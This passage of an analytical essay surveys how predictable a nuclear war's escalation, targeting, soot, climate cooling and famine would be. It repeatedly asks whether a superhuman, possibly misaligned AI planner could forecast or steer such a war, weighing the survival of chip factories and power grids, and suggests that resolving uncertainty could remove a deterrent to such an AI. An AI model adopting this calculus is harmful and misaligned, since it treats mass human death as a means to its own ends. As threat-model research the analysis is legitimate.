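A president does not have to follow any prepared plan. The Department of Defense distinguishes deliberate plans, which officers write in advance for particular enemies, from adaptive planning during a crisis. The Arms Control Association quotes Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, as saying that the large options could cause a catastrophe or, "more plausibly", lead the political leadership to say no. Colby was arguing for new limited options, so he had a reason to describe the existing ones as unusable. Still, if the official in charge of nuclear policy doubts that a president would carry out a plan, an outsider should not treat the plan as a forecast.

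Launch on warning means firing before the enemy's warheads land. It leaves a leader only minutes to decide, which makes him more likely to choose from a prepared list, so the choices planners made years earlier matter more. Enemy warheads aimed at missile silos may also hit empty ones. The United States keeps the ability to launch while under attack, but its guidance says it does not depend on doing so.

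An analyst could also forecast a leader's choices correctly and still be wrong about the war, because an attack may kill the leader and leave the decisions to someone else. SIOP-62 listed 103 government control centres in the Soviet Union and China as targets, and History News Network's *Reagan's Nuclear War Briefing Declassified* reports that a 1982 briefing named the Kremlin leadership as a primary target of retaliation. A successor or surviving officer would then have to decide, perhaps without knowing what the enemy had already hit. British prime ministers write sealed letters telling submarine commanders what to do if the government no longer exists, and nobody else knows what the letters say.

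### Which weapons arrive, and who joins in

Some weapons never leave the ground. The Joint Chiefs estimated in 1961 that even a pre-emptive American attack would severely damage only 42 per cent of Soviet strategic forces, according to Unredacted. Other weapons break down, miss or are stopped by defences. Planners allow for this by sending several weapons at one target. Suppose that each weapon has a 75 per cent chance of destroying its target and that failures are independent. Two weapons then have a 94 per cent chance of destroying the target, and three have a 98 per cent chance. If planners send three, the target will almost certainly be destroyed, but the number of weapons that work is much less certain. There is a 42 per cent chance that all three work, a 42 per cent chance that exactly two do, and a 14 per cent chance that only one does.

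If weapons fail independently, an analyst could predict fairly well how many of a thousand targets would be struck, while remaining unsure about each one. The total is harder to predict when failures share a cause, since a design fault in a missile or a defence that works much better than expected may make hundreds of weapons fail together. Weapons that miss would also land elsewhere, and Burr records that White House scientists and Army and Navy leaders worried that stray SIOP weapons would "kill a lot of Russians and Chinese".

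Researchers usually deal with all of this by assuming that half of the available weapons explode on their targets, while the rest stay in reserve, break down, or are destroyed by enemy attacks or defences. A 1985 study estimated that this rule was accurate to within a factor of two, and the National Academies used it again in 2025. Estimates made this way go out of date quickly. The National Academies committee based its scenario of a war between the United States and China on an estimate of 500 Chinese warheads. SIPRI's 2026 estimate is around 620, so half would now be about 310 rather than 250.

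Other nuclear states may join the war. The National Academies assumed in 1985 that every member of NATO and the Warsaw Pact would take part in a war between the United States and the Soviet Union and become a target. The 2025 committee left out a three-way war between the United States, Russia and China. Its arsenal table also omits Israel, as Walter Pincus notes in The Cipher Brief's *The Real Impact of a Nuclear Bomb*. Britain and France together have about 515 warheads, and using half of them against Russia would add roughly 260 to the committee's 2,000.

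### Two attempts to describe a war

The 2025 study specified how many warheads of each size would explode and whether they would fall in or near urban areas (places with more than 100,000 people), as a starting point for research on smoke and climate. Its figures add up to these totals, in which one megaton equals the explosive power of a million tons of TNT.

| War | Warheads | Yield of each warhead | Warheads in or near urban areas | Total explosive power | Explosive power in or near urban areas |
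|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States and Russia | 2,000 | 100 kilotons to 1 megaton | 400 (20%) | 815 megatons | 88 megatons |
| United States and China | 400 | 100 kilotons to 1 megaton | 180 (45%) | 154 megatons | 84 megatons |
| India and Pakistan | 150 | 20 kilotons | 20 (13%) | 3 megatons | 0.4 megatons |
| A single demonstration | 1 | 20 kilotons | 0 | 0.02 megatons | 0 |

The scenario for a war between the United States and Russia uses five times as many warheads as the one for a war with China, but almost the same explosive power falls in or near urban areas, so comparing only the number of warheads would misjudge the relative damage to cities. The National Academies committee assigned no probability to any of these scenarios and said that the number of warheads in each could be more than twice as high or less than half as high. It also put the uncertainty of human factors outside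 the study's scope, according to the preface.

Princeton Science and Global Security's *Plan A* (Glaser, 2022) instead simulates one war from start to finish. It combines estimates of deployed weapons, likely targets and the order of attack, and calculates casualties with data from NUKEMAP, a simulator of nuclear explosions. During a conventional war, Russia fires a nuclear warning shot from near Kaliningrad and NATO answers with a single air strike. Russia then fires 300 warheads at NATO bases and troops, and NATO replies with about 180, causing 2.6 million casualties within hours. Next, NATO fires 600 warheads at Russia's nuclear forces. Russia launches on warning, and another 3.4 million people are killed or injured in 45 minutes. Finally, each side attacks the other's 30 most populated cities and economic centres with five to ten warheads per target, adding 85.3 million casualties in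 another 45 minutes. The total is 91.5 million casualties, including 34.1 million deaths.

Glaser told Princeton Alumni Weekly that the simulation is not meant as a forecast. It counts only deaths and injuries from the explosions themselves, not from fallout. Leaving out fallout matters most for the attacks on nuclear forces, because destroying a buried silo usually requires an explosion at or near the ground, which throws up radioactive dust. Glaser cites an earlier estimate that fallout and other effects from an attack on a single Russian missile field, about 150 miles from Moscow, would kill several million people. An attack on that one field could therefore cause about as many casualties as *Plan A* estimates for the whole counterforce phase on both sides.

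### How much one assumption matters

*Plan A* estimates 91.5 million immediate casualties, but only about 6 million without its last phase, in which the two sides attack cities. That phase uses 300 to 600 warheads, no more than NATO alone fires at Russian nuclear forces in the previous phase. So the casualty total depends mainly on whether leaders decide to attack cities, and much less on how many warheads they use.

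The National Academies' figures also depend on assumptions about targeting. In the war between the United States and Russia, 20 per cent of the 2,000 warheads, or 400, fall in or near urban areas. That number would be 560 at the 28 per cent assumed in the 1985 study, and 900 at the 45 per cent that the committee used for the war with China. The total number of warheads might also be half or double the estimate. With 1,000 warheads and a 20 per cent urban share, 200 would fall in or near urban areas, but with 4,000 warheads and a 45 per cent share, 1,800 would. Each figure in this ninefold range comes from a published assumption. The range also affects climate estimates, because cities contain the most fuel for the fires that produce soot.

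Some researchers avoid the problem by assuming a particular attack. The US Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, did this in its 1979 study *The Effects of Nuclear War*. The study ignored the events leading up to each attack "because their prediction is impossible". It also assumed that no further attacks followed, though it called that assumption questionable at best. This is a sensible way to study the effects of a given attack, but it does not help predict which attack would happen.

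### What fixed targets reveal

The case for more confidence is that many targets stay in place for decades, and satellites can photograph them. These include missile silos, bomber bases, submarine ports, weapon stores and most command posts. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, showed how much outsiders can infer from this by building a computer model of an American attack on Russia (NRDC 2001). The model assigned warheads to targets under different limits on the size and readiness of the force, and the study examined each class of Russian nuclear site separately. Its general picture would still be useful today, because American plans have targeted enemy nuclear forces since SIOP-62. Acton criticises that policy in *Optimal Deterrence* but agrees that it still guides American strategy.

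Geography also reduces the uncertainty about targets. In all four of the National Academies' scenarios, every warhead explodes north of latitude 8° north, so southern Africa, Australia and most of South America are not attacked directly. Analysts who considered the American bases in Australia might expect strikes there. Even if these regions were spared, that would do little to help an AI that depends on the most advanced chips, because those chips are made mainly in Taiwan, South Korea and the United States.

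An analyst can predict with fair confidence where a large counterforce attack would fall. Submarines at sea and mobile launchers are harder to locate, and the analyst could not be sure that the silos would still have missiles in them. But knowing the fixed sites does little to help the analyst predict whether leaders would go on to attack cities, and in *Plan A* the attacks on cities cause about 93 per cent of the immediate casualties.

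Whether a particular factory, port or power grid would be destroyed depends on the same choice, and on what is near it. SIOP planners used the idea of a "target island", a group of sites close enough together for one explosion to destroy them all. A factory of no military interest might therefore be destroyed because it stood beside a rail yard, or survive if planners chose a smaller weapon or a different aim point. Power could also fail in areas that no weapon hit, if the attack destroyed power stations or lines elsewhere.

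Suppose a chip factory has a 90 per cent chance of surviving a war confined to military targets and a 20 per cent chance of surviving one that spreads to cities. If the chance of the war spreading is 30 per cent, the factory's overall chance of survival is 69 per cent. If the chance of spreading is 70 per cent, the factory's chance falls to 41 per cent. An AI would probably also need a power station and a port. If each has the same odds as the factory, and their survival is independent within each kind of war, the chance that all three survive is 51 per cent in the first case and 22 per cent in the second. Better maps and engineering data would improve the estimates for each site, but the chance of the war spreading would still depend on what a few leaders, or their successors, decided after it began.

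## Estimating the effects on climate and food

If leaders did attack cities, soot from the fires could rise into the stratosphere, the layer of air above the weather, and block sunlight for years, even over places that no warhead hit. Researchers estimate the harm by following a chain of causes: how many fires the explosions start, how much fuel burns, how much soot the fires produce, how much of it reaches the stratosphere and how long it stays there, how far the Earth cools, how much food farmers lose, and how many people die. They measure soot in teragrams (Tg), each equal to a million tonnes.

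An error early in the chain carries through to the end. The National Academies judged in 2025 that scientists understand the climate's response to soot, the middle of the chain, fairly well. Scientists know much less about fires in cities and about how societies would cope with the damage.

### Forty years of dispute

In 1982 Paul Crutzen and John Birks suggested that forest fires after a nuclear war could darken the sky for weeks. In 1983 Richard Turco, Brian Toon, Carl Sagan and two colleagues launched the idea of nuclear winter with a paper arguing that cities mattered more than forests because they hold much more fuel. In their main case, a 5,000-megaton war, sunlight fell to a few per cent of normal and the land cooled to between −15 and −25 °C. That war was about six times as large as the 815-megaton war between the United States and Russia in the National Academies' scenarios.

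The 1983 model treated the atmosphere as a single column of air, so it could not show how much the oceans would limit cooling on land. A three-dimensional simulation published the same year included that effect and still produced large temperature drops over the continents, according to *Nuclear Winter Responses to Nuclear War Between the United States and Russia* (Coupe, Bardeen and colleagues, 2019). *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (Ross, 2025) reports that official studies later in the decade softened the most extreme predictions but upheld the general conclusion.

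Sagan concluded from this work that even a country that destroyed its enemy without suffering a single hit might not survive the cold that followed, so it would have a selfish reason not to strike first. Robock and Toon later called this "self-assured destruction". The argument that a misaligned AI would avoid nuclear war is partly a version of Sagan's, because famine could kill the people who run the AI's power stations. Edward Teller, a physicist at the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory, did not directly dispute that the Earth might cool, but answered that nobody knew enough to say how a war would alter the climate.

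Ross, a historian who openly criticizes the weapons laboratories, says the two sides have mostly divided by employer ever since. Scientists at universities and civilian agencies tend to predict severe cooling, while those at the laboratories that design American warheads tend to doubt it.

### From explosions to soot

The flash of a nuclear explosion ignites materials kilometres away, and the blast breaks up buildings and starts more fires in the wreckage. The blast can also put out flames that the flash has just lit, and the National Academies say that scientists do not understand this interaction well. Local conditions also affect the fires. The Hiroshima bomb caused a firestorm, in which many fires merge and draw in air from all sides, but the more powerful bomb dropped on Nagasaki, in hillier terrain, did not.

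Fire scientists know much less about the fuel in cities than about the fuel in forests. A common rule is that a firestorm needs at least 4 grams of fuel per square centimetre of ground. Old wooden cities easily exceeded that. Builders now use more concrete, and homes and offices hold more plastic, so the National Academies warn that past city fires may be poor guides to modern ones. Nobody knows how well rubble burns compared with standing buildings, or how much firefighters could do after an attack.

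Researchers also have to guess how much soot a given amount of fuel produces, because they have no measurements of smoke from burning buildings, as Toon points out in CISAC's *The Science of Nuclear Winter* (2026), a Stanford lecture summary. In 1990 Turco and his co-authors estimated that an all-out war between NATO and the Warsaw Pact would produce 20 to 290 Tg of soot. Cheung, Kushner and colleagues (2025) still quote that range in *Unexpected land-surface warming following a low-to-moderate forcing hypothetical nuclear war*.

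The standard soot estimate for a war between the United States and Russia is 150 Tg. Coupe and colleagues rounded it down from an earlier estimate of 180 Tg, which assumed 4,400 warheads of 100 kilotons aimed at urban areas. That is 440 megatons on cities, whereas the National Academies' scenario has 400 warheads, totaling 88 megatons, in or near cities. If soot were proportional to the number of urban warheads, that scenario would produce about 14 Tg, and if it were proportional to explosive power, about 30 Tg. Both figures could be too low, because attackers might hit the densest districts first, which would produce more soot per warhead. Still, much of the difference between a catastrophic estimate and a moderate one comes from the choice of targets rather than from assumptions about fire or climate.

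The same is true of a war between India and Pakistan. In the usual scenario, 100 weapons of 15 kilotons each hit cities and produce about 5 Tg of soot. The National Academies assume 150 larger weapons, with only 20 of them hitting in or near urban areas. Scaling that scenario in the same two ways would give roughly 1 Tg.

### How much soot rises high enough

Rain washes soot out of the lower atmosphere within days or weeks, so soot there does little lasting harm. It reaches the stratosphere only if a fire is hot enough to carry it up about 10 kilometres or more. Water vapour in the smoke can help by condensing into cloud, which releases heat and pushes the smoke higher, but the cloud can also produce rain that removes the soot. If the soot gets high enough, sunlight heats the black particles, which warm the surrounding air and so keep rising, a process called self-lofting.

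In *Climatic consequences of regional nuclear conflicts*, Robock, Oman and colleagues (2007) simulated the 100-weapon war between India and Pakistan and found cooling and reduced rainfall that lasted for years. They attributed this to the dense fuel in modern cities and to strong subtropical sunlight, which lifts the smoke higher. Like most such studies, theirs started with soot already high in the atmosphere.

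Scientists at Los Alamos, another American weapons laboratory, tried to calculate how the soot would reach high altitudes. In *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange*, Reisner, D'Angelo and colleagues (2018) simulated the same war from the fireball to the burning city to the global climate. Their fires produced 3.7 Tg of soot, close to the usual 5 Tg, but the vast majority of it stayed below about 12 kilometres. None of their simulations produced a nuclear winter, and significant effects on global temperature ended within five years. But when they placed 5 Tg of soot between 9 and 13 kilometres up, their results were similar to those of earlier studies. The two groups therefore agree about how high soot affects the climate, but not about how much soot rises that high.

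In a 2019 criticism, Robock, Toon and Charles Bardeen said that the fires in the Los Alamos simulation had too little fuel, more like a suburb than a city centre, and too much wind. They also objected that the simulation left out the heat released by cloud formation and covered too short a time, about 40 minutes. Reisner's group answered in *Reply to Comment by Robock et al* (2019). The group ran new simulations with more fuel, said that its winds of 2.4 metres per second were below the level that prevents a firestorm, and argued that most soot capable of rising would rise early. It accepted that its simulations had not produced a firestorm, but thought one unlikely in the dense centres of Indian and Pakistani cities, where most buildings are concrete. It also accepted that the effect of cloud formation needed more research.

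The group noted that its estimate of soot was an upper limit because it had counted all the burnt fuel as soot. Even so, only about 6 per cent of the soot, roughly 0.2 Tg out of 3.2, reached the stratosphere in one of its main simulations. The share was still about 6 per cent with about eighteen times the fuel needed for a firestorm. In the climate simulations on the other side of the dispute, rain removes 20 to 28 per cent of the soot and the rest stays up. The two sides' estimates of the share that reaches the stratosphere therefore differ by a factor of about twelve.

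A third group, Wagman and colleagues, partly reconciles the other two groups' findings. *Examining the Climate Effects of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange* (2020) joined a detailed model of individual smoke plumes to a global climate model and found that the result depended on the kind of district that burned. Fires in dense city centres cooled the Earth by 1 to 1.5 °C, while fires in suburbs had little or no effect, ZME Science reports. The soot's cooling effect lasted about four years, compared with 8 to 15 in earlier work. Wagman's team worked at Lawrence Livermore, where Teller had led the opposition in the 1980s, so a scientist's employer does not fully predict their findings.

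The Los Alamos simulations include the fire, which most others leave out, but they omit moisture, which affects both how high smoke rises and how much soot rains out. Until someone simulates a burning city with moisture included, neither 6 per cent nor 75 per cent is a safe figure to use alone. There is more reason to trust the Livermore team's finding that cooling depends heavily on whether dense districts burn.

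### Evidence from real smoke

Real fires provide some checks on these estimates, though none closely resembles a nuclear attack. In early 1991 retreating Iraqi troops set fire to more than 600 Kuwaiti oil wells, some of which burned until November. Sagan and others had warned that the smoke might reach the stratosphere and damage harvests in South Asia. Peter Hobbs and Lawrence Radke, who flew through the smoke that spring, reported in *Science* in 1992 that it absorbed 75 to 80 per cent of the sunlight over parts of the Gulf but probably had no significant effect on the global climate. The wells gave off less soot than expected, about 3,400 tonnes a day, and the smoke was less black than expected, stayed low and soon left the air.

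Sagan's forecast was wrong, and the case shows that even a great deal of dark smoke may not reach the stratosphere. But it is weaker evidence about burning cities than it might seem, because the wells were hundreds of separate fires spread over open desert, not one mass fire. At the rate they burned, they would have taken about four years to produce 5 Tg of soot.

Wildfires have since put smoke into the stratosphere several times. In August 2017, fires in British Columbia sent up a few tenths of a teragram of smoke, only a few per cent of it black carbon, the part of soot that absorbs sunlight. The smoke warmed the surrounding air by about 7 °C and climbed from about 12 kilometres to above 20 within weeks, according to Coupe and colleagues. Smoke from the Australian fires of 2019 also rose, and modellers estimate that it warmed the southern stratosphere and thinned the ozone there for six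 months.

Self-lofting is a fact, but it is still unclear whether city fires would deliver enough soot to the height where it begins. The Australian fires put 0.9 Tg of smoke into the stratosphere, but only 2.5 per cent of it, about 0.02 Tg, was black carbon. The 5 Tg assumed for a war between India and Pakistan is more than 200 times as much. Reisner and colleagues read wildfires and volcanic eruptions as evidence that large cooling is unlikely, while their opponents cite wildfires as proof of the mechanism. Both sides can cite wildfires because these fires confirm the mechanism at a small scale but do not test how much soot a war would send into the stratosphere.

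The closest precedent is the American bombing of Japan in 1945, which burned large parts of more than 60 cities. Robock later looked for a drop in temperature caused by the fires but could not separate one from the climate's natural variation. But the raids were spread over months, and historians do not know how much of the smoke rose high enough to affect the climate.

### How long the soot stays up and how far the Earth cools

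The lifetime of soot is the time it takes for the amount to fall to about 37 per cent of its starting value. Mills, Toon and colleagues (2014), in *Multidecadal global cooling and unprecedented ozone loss following a regional nuclear conflict*, calculated a lifetime of 8.7 years for 5 Tg over India and Pakistan, compared with 4 to 6.5 years in earlier studies. Coupe and colleagues found 3.5 years for 150 Tg. One reason for the difference is particle size. The 2014 simulations kept the particles small, but Coupe's team let them stick together and grow to more than ten times their starting radius, and larger particles fall faster. After five years, 56 per cent of the soot would remain with a lifetime of 8.7 years, and 24 per cent with a lifetime of 3.5 years.

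Even with a shorter soot lifetime, the cooling is large. In Coupe's simulation, sunlight at the ground stayed below 40 per cent of normal for three years and took about ten years to recover. The Earth was 9.5 °C colder on average after one year, and much of the Northern Hemisphere had freezing temperatures in summer. Because the oceans warmed slowly, temperatures were still 0.5 to 1 °C below normal up to 15 years after the war. An older and much coarser model gave similar results for the same amount of soot, and the global temperature fell by more than 8 °C in both models.

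That agreement is reassuring about the climate models, but it is no evidence that a war would produce 150 Tg, because both simulations started with that amount. The table compares the main results. The entry for Ukraine and Russia comes from a 2026 study by Ananth Ranjithkumar and colleagues, reported in *Un conflicto nuclear en la frontera entre Ucrania y Rusia podría alterar* (Piacente, 2026).

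| Study | War | Soot | Effect on temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coupe and colleagues | United States and Russia, 4,400 warheads | 150 Tg, assumed | 9.5 °C colder after a year |
| Cheung and colleagues | A partial war between the United States and Russia | 12 to 24 Tg, assumed | 0.2 to 0.6 °C colder, average of years 6 to 15 |
| Ranjithkumar and colleagues | Ukraine and Russia | 5 Tg, assumed | About 1 °C colder in the Northern Hemisphere in the first year |
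| Wagman and colleagues, dense cities | India and Pakistan, 100 warheads | Calculated from simulated smoke plumes | 1 to 1.5 °C colder |
| Wagman and colleagues, suburbs | India and Pakistan, 100 warheads | Calculated from simulated smoke plumes | Little or none |
| Reisner and colleagues | India and Pakistan, 100 warheads | 3.7 Tg, calculated, mostly below 12 km | Small, and over within five years |

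Cooling is not proportional to soot. Coupe's team assumed thirty times as much soot as the 5 Tg studies but found only about six to ten times as much cooling, because once smoke blocks most of the light, adding more makes less difference. With smaller amounts of soot, cooling can instead grow faster than soot. Cheung and colleagues found that doubling the soot from 12 to 24 Tg put more than two and a half times as much above about 15 kilometres, because thicker smoke heats up more and rises further.

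In their simulation of a January war with 12 Tg of soot, the Earth's surface was about 0.4 °C warmer than normal in the first summer, before a long period of cooling. They think the hot smoke sent extra heat back to the ground. This is a preprint based on a model with a coarse stratosphere, and other groups may not reproduce the result. But few researchers had simulated wars of this size before, and the first use of this model for the purpose gave an unexpected result.

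Global averages also obscure the effects on the regions that matter most. Ranjithkumar's team assumed 5 Tg of soot and found average cooling of about 1 °C in the Northern Hemisphere, but up to 5 °C in Russia and 4 °C in the United States. In Coupe's simulation, soot drifted into the Southern Hemisphere after two weeks, so southern countries would lose sunlight even if, as the National Academies assumed, no warheads struck them.

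### Crops and deaths

Cooling harms crops mainly by shortening the growing season, and reduced light and rain add to the damage. Engineering Evil's *A nuclear conflict anywhere on Earth would cause global crop crisis* (2020) republishes a press release on a study that combined climate, crop and economic models to estimate the effects of a nuclear war between India and Pakistan. The study projected a decade of global cooling and a severe decline in harvests far from the fighting.

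Lili Xia and colleagues published the best-known famine estimates in *Nature Food* in 2022. They ran crop and fishery models for six amounts of soot from 5 to 150 Tg. With 5 Tg, calories from crops worldwide fell by about 7 per cent over the first five years, and about 255 million people had too little food to survive by the end of the second year. That number was about 2.5 billion with 47 Tg, from a much larger war between India and Pakistan, and more than 5 billion with 150 Tg.

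These estimates depend on human choices as much as on the weather. The headline figures assume that countries stop trading food, which would starve importers while exporters still had enough. Fewer people could starve if governments cooperated better, farmers switched crops or people ate grain meant for animals. The toll could also be higher, because governments might cooperate even less and the crop models leave out war damage to ports, fertiliser plants and fuel supplies. Robock and Toon co-wrote the study, and its soot figures come from their side of the dispute. The study therefore estimates how many people would starve if a given amount of soot were in the stratosphere, but it does not support the claim that this much soot would get there.

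Even for a given amount of soot, crop scientists have little to check their models against. They have studied gradual warming in detail, but the National Academies warn that they cannot simply reverse those results to predict the effects of sudden cooling, which would leave farmers and ecosystems no time to adapt.

A nuclear war could also damage the ozone layer, which protects living things from ultraviolet light. Hot soot warms the stratosphere and speeds up the reactions that destroy ozone. Mills and colleagues calculated losses of 20 to 50 per cent over populated areas after a war between India and Pakistan. Le Page (2026), in *A nuclear war between India and Pakistan could destroy the ozone layer*, reports a conference paper by Zhihong Zhuo and colleagues. It found that such a war could do as much damage to the ozone layer as a larger one between the United States and Russia, because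 it would take place nearer the tropics. If so, a planner could not assume that a smaller war would be safer in every respect.

Toon says in his CISAC summary that estimates of deaths range from none to the whole population of the Earth. He thinks explosions could kill hundreds of millions of people, and famine and social collapse perhaps ten times as many. The RAND team judges that a single nuclear winter would probably not kill everyone, and a comparison with the asteroid impact 66 million years ago supports this. The impact put tens of thousands of teragrams of soot into the air, at least a hundred times the 150 Tg in Coupe's simulation, and light then fell below 1 per cent of normal. The comparison is much less reassuring for an AI that needs chip factories and a working power grid, because it could lose these even if some people survived.

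### The National Academies' findings and the reaction

The National Academies committee did no modelling and did not estimate a temperature change or death toll for any of its four war scenarios. It reviewed each step in the chain of effects, found that uncertainty accumulates from one to the next, and concluded that missing data and untested models "fundamentally constrain" any precise estimate. The largest gaps in the physical science concern fires and their emissions, and the committee asked government agencies to fund better maps of urban fuel, measurements of smoke and more realistic models of burning cities.

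The committee also wanted several research groups to run their models on the same war scenarios and compare the results, as climate scientists routinely do for global warming. It largely avoided taking sides between Los Alamos and its critics. At the launch, members said that only wars with many detonations were likely to put enough particles into the stratosphere to affect the whole world, and that for smaller wars the answer was "context dependent", according to Exchange Monitor's *NNSA and National Academies roll out study on enviro effects*.

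Neither camp has treated the findings as a defeat. Ross calls the report comprehensive but cautious, and complains that weapons scientists, who have far more money, do not work with their civilian colleagues. He also criticises Manvendra Dubey, a Los Alamos climate scientist who told the committee that researchers needed to be "very even handed". Ross argues that preferring moderate estimates to severe ones regardless of the evidence is itself a bias. He has a point, but it applies equally to anyone who prefers severe estimates because they discourage war. Reisner's group said in 2019 that critical gaps prevented any meaningful estimate of the chance of a nuclear winter, which is close to what the committee found. Toon also accepts the committee's list of gaps, but complains that no US federal agency has started a research programme to fill them.

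Cheung's group has also studied the question with a new climate model, though not as part of an organised comparison. The UN General Assembly set up a 21-member panel, appointed by the Secretary-General, to study the effects of nuclear war from the first days to the following decades. Its report is due in 2027, according to *Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War*, a page by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA). The panel held a consultation in New York in April 2026, described in Human Rights Now's *Report on the Side Event at the 2026 NPT Review Conference II* (2026), and a session in Geneva in September. The Japan Times reports that Masao Tomonaga, a Nagasaki survivor and doctor who is one of the panel's deputy chairs, said after its first meeting that he hoped to show that a nuclear war "would annihilate the human race". Even the 150 Tg studies do not support so strong a claim, and the panel's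 calculations will deserve more weight than what its members expect to find.

### Weather and missing measurements

Some of the uncertainty comes from the weather on the day. The atmosphere is chaotic, so tiny differences at the start grow until prediction fails, and nobody could say months ahead whether rain would wash out the soot from a particular burning city. But in simulations by Cheung and colleagues, the starting weather affected global cooling far less than the amount of soot did. They ran each war several times from different starting conditions, and the average cooling in years 6 to 15 was 0.62 °C with 24 Tg of soot and 0.17 °C with 12 Tg, with margins of error of 0.05 and 0.03 °C. Coupe's team simulated its war only once, because so much soot overwhelms natural variation.

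Chance differences between fires also average out when there are many of them. Suppose each of 100 city fires has an even chance of putting its soot into the stratosphere. If the fires are independent, between 40 and 60 will almost always do so. With only four fires, any number from none to all four is quite possible. The differences average out less if all the cities burn under the same weather, as they might in a war fought during the South Asian monsoon.

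Most of the uncertainty about soot comes from things nobody has measured. Satellites can now map the type and volume of a city's buildings, which would show how much fuel the city holds. Researchers could sample smoke from burning buildings and fly through more wildfire plumes, as Toon suggests. Nobody can test a complete nuclear firestorm, but better data on its parts would resolve some of the disagreement between Los Alamos and its critics.

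A rough calculation gives a wide but still informative range for the soot that would reach the stratosphere. Turco's group estimated that an all-out Cold War exchange would produce 20 to 290 Tg of soot. If between 6 and 80 per cent of it reaches the stratosphere, a range that covers both sides of the dispute, multiplying the lowest figures gives about 1 Tg and multiplying the highest gives about 230. But if the two quantities are independent, both are unlikely to be at the same extreme. Assuming each range has a 90 per cent chance of containing the true value, with probability distributed symmetrically on a logarithmic scale, the combined range is about 3 to 110 Tg, with a middle value near 17. The lower end would cause a cold spell and poor harvests, and the upper end a nuclear winter.

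This calculation assumes a war of a given size. Coupe and colleagues write that the greatest uncertainty is the number of weapons, their yields and their targets, and that research cannot reduce it.

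## Judging how much a superhuman planner could predict or steer

Climate researchers cannot see inside governments, so they cannot work out how many weapons a war would use or where those weapons would land. A superhuman planner might have better sensors, better spies and a better understanding of people. The uncertainties about escalation, targets and climate fall into four kinds, and greater intelligence would help much more with some than with others.

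| Kind of uncertainty | Example in a nuclear war | What a far more intelligent planner could do |
|---|---|---|
| Chaotic dynamics | Whether rain washes the soot out of one burning city | Very little more than a few weeks ahead, though averages over many cities are easier |
| Missing data | How much fuel modern cities hold and how much soot it produces | A great deal, if it can also take measurements |
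| Private information | How much a government would concede to avoid war, or where its submarines are | A fair amount, though people work hard to hide it |
| Choices not yet made | Whether a leader would go on to attack cities | Estimate the odds, but probably not know the answer |

### Chaos and the prediction horizon

Edward Lorenz, a meteorologist at MIT, built a famous example of a chaotic system in 1963 from three equations with no randomness in them, according to Physics Today's *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples*. Errors in such a system grow exponentially. If a forecaster's first measurement is slightly wrong, the error after a time t is roughly the initial error multiplied by e^(λt). The symbol λ, the Lyapunov exponent, is the rate at which errors grow. The forecast stops being useful when the error reaches the largest size the forecaster can tolerate, and solving for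 that moment gives the prediction horizon, T:

T = (1/λ) ln(tolerance / initial error)

Suppose errors in a weather forecast double every two days, which makes λ about 0.35 per day. If the initial error is one thirty-second of the tolerance, the forecast fails after five doublings, or ten days. Measurements a thousand times better allow about ten more doublings, which extends the horizon from 10 days to about 30. Another thousandfold improvement adds only 20 more. A forecast for a year ahead would need measurements more than 10^53 times better than the original ones, which no instrument could provide. The real atmosphere is harder to predict than this example, because errors in small eddies grow much faster than errors in large weather systems.

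Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, apply this reasoning to an AI with unlimited computing power that still has to obey the laws of physics. They write that after about ten days, weather simulations do worse than a guess based on the local historical climate. A superintelligence could extend that limit somewhat, but it could not remove atomic-scale uncertainty, which chaos eventually amplifies. Heninger (2023) illustrates this with pinball. Each time the ball hits a disk, the uncertainty in its position grows about fivefold, so an error the size of an atom becomes as large as the disks after 12 bounces. By the same arithmetic, measuring the ball a thousand times more precisely would extend the forecast by only about four bounces. Ganguly (2025) treats such limits on prediction as applying to AI in general, even with larger models and more computing power.

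Machine learning can predict some chaotic systems further ahead than many people expected. Gilpin (2023) tested 24 forecasting methods on 135 simple chaotic systems and found that the best gave accurate predictions for up to two dozen Lyapunov times, where one Lyapunov time is 1/λ. Errors grow about 26 billion-fold over that period, so such forecasts need almost perfect data. With measurements accurate to one part in a thousand, the error would grow as large as the quantity measured in about seven Lyapunov times. AI weather models fail to reproduce how tiny disturbances grow in the real atmosphere, according to a study by Selz and Craig reported in Eos' *AI Meets Its Match*. A planner that relied on such a model could overestimate how far ahead it could predict.

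Chaos matters less for a nuclear war than the phrase "too chaotic to control" suggests. Heninger and Johnson accept that the statistics of simple chaotic systems are often predictable even when the details are not, which is why scientists can say something about the climate decades ahead but not about rain next month. Cheung's simulations of long-term cooling fit this pattern. Heninger and Johnson also note that some chaotic systems lack stable statistics because they can settle into different patterns depending on how they begin. Nobody has shown that the atmosphere would behave this way after a nuclear war, but there are no observations of it under those conditions.

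### Data that nobody has collected

A superhuman planner couldn't work out by thought alone how much plastic there is in Karachi's apartment blocks, but someone could measure it. The planner could also learn more from existing data, such as satellite maps of buildings and records of wildfire plumes. It might also write a simulation of a burning city that includes moisture, which climate scientists still lack.

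Fire research could greatly narrow estimates of how much soot a war would put in the stratosphere. The rough estimate is 3 to 110 Tg, a range of about 40-fold, and it depends on how much soot the war would produce and what share would rise high enough, both of which are uncertain. If research narrowed each to a twofold range, multiplying the extremes would give a fourfold range overall. But fire research would not narrow the ninefold range in how many warheads might fall in or near cities in a war between the United States and Russia.

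Better knowledge of nuclear winter would not necessarily deter an AI. If the true figure for soot is near 3 Tg, a planner would learn that the climate was a smaller obstacle than today's scientists fear. If it is near 110 Tg, the planner would find that a war would probably cause a famine that could destroy the industries it relies on. The present uncertainty may itself deter a cautious AI, and research could remove that deterrent.

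### What governments hide

Some of what a planner would need to know is already in somebody's head or in a government's files. Gartzke (1999) argues in *War Is in the Error Term* that this hidden knowledge is the main reason nobody can reliably forecast which disputes will become wars. The error term is the part of a statistical model that accounts for whatever the known causes don't explain.

Gartzke starts from the idea that war is wasteful, so rational states would rather agree beforehand on the terms they expect to end up with. Anything both sides know, such as who has the larger army, can go into that agreement. They fight when one misjudges what the other will accept, and each has a reason to exaggerate its resolve. Gartzke compares this to poker. If every player always held the same cards and everyone knew what they were, nobody would bet, because the losers would fold at once. In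 his account, war also depends on hidden information.

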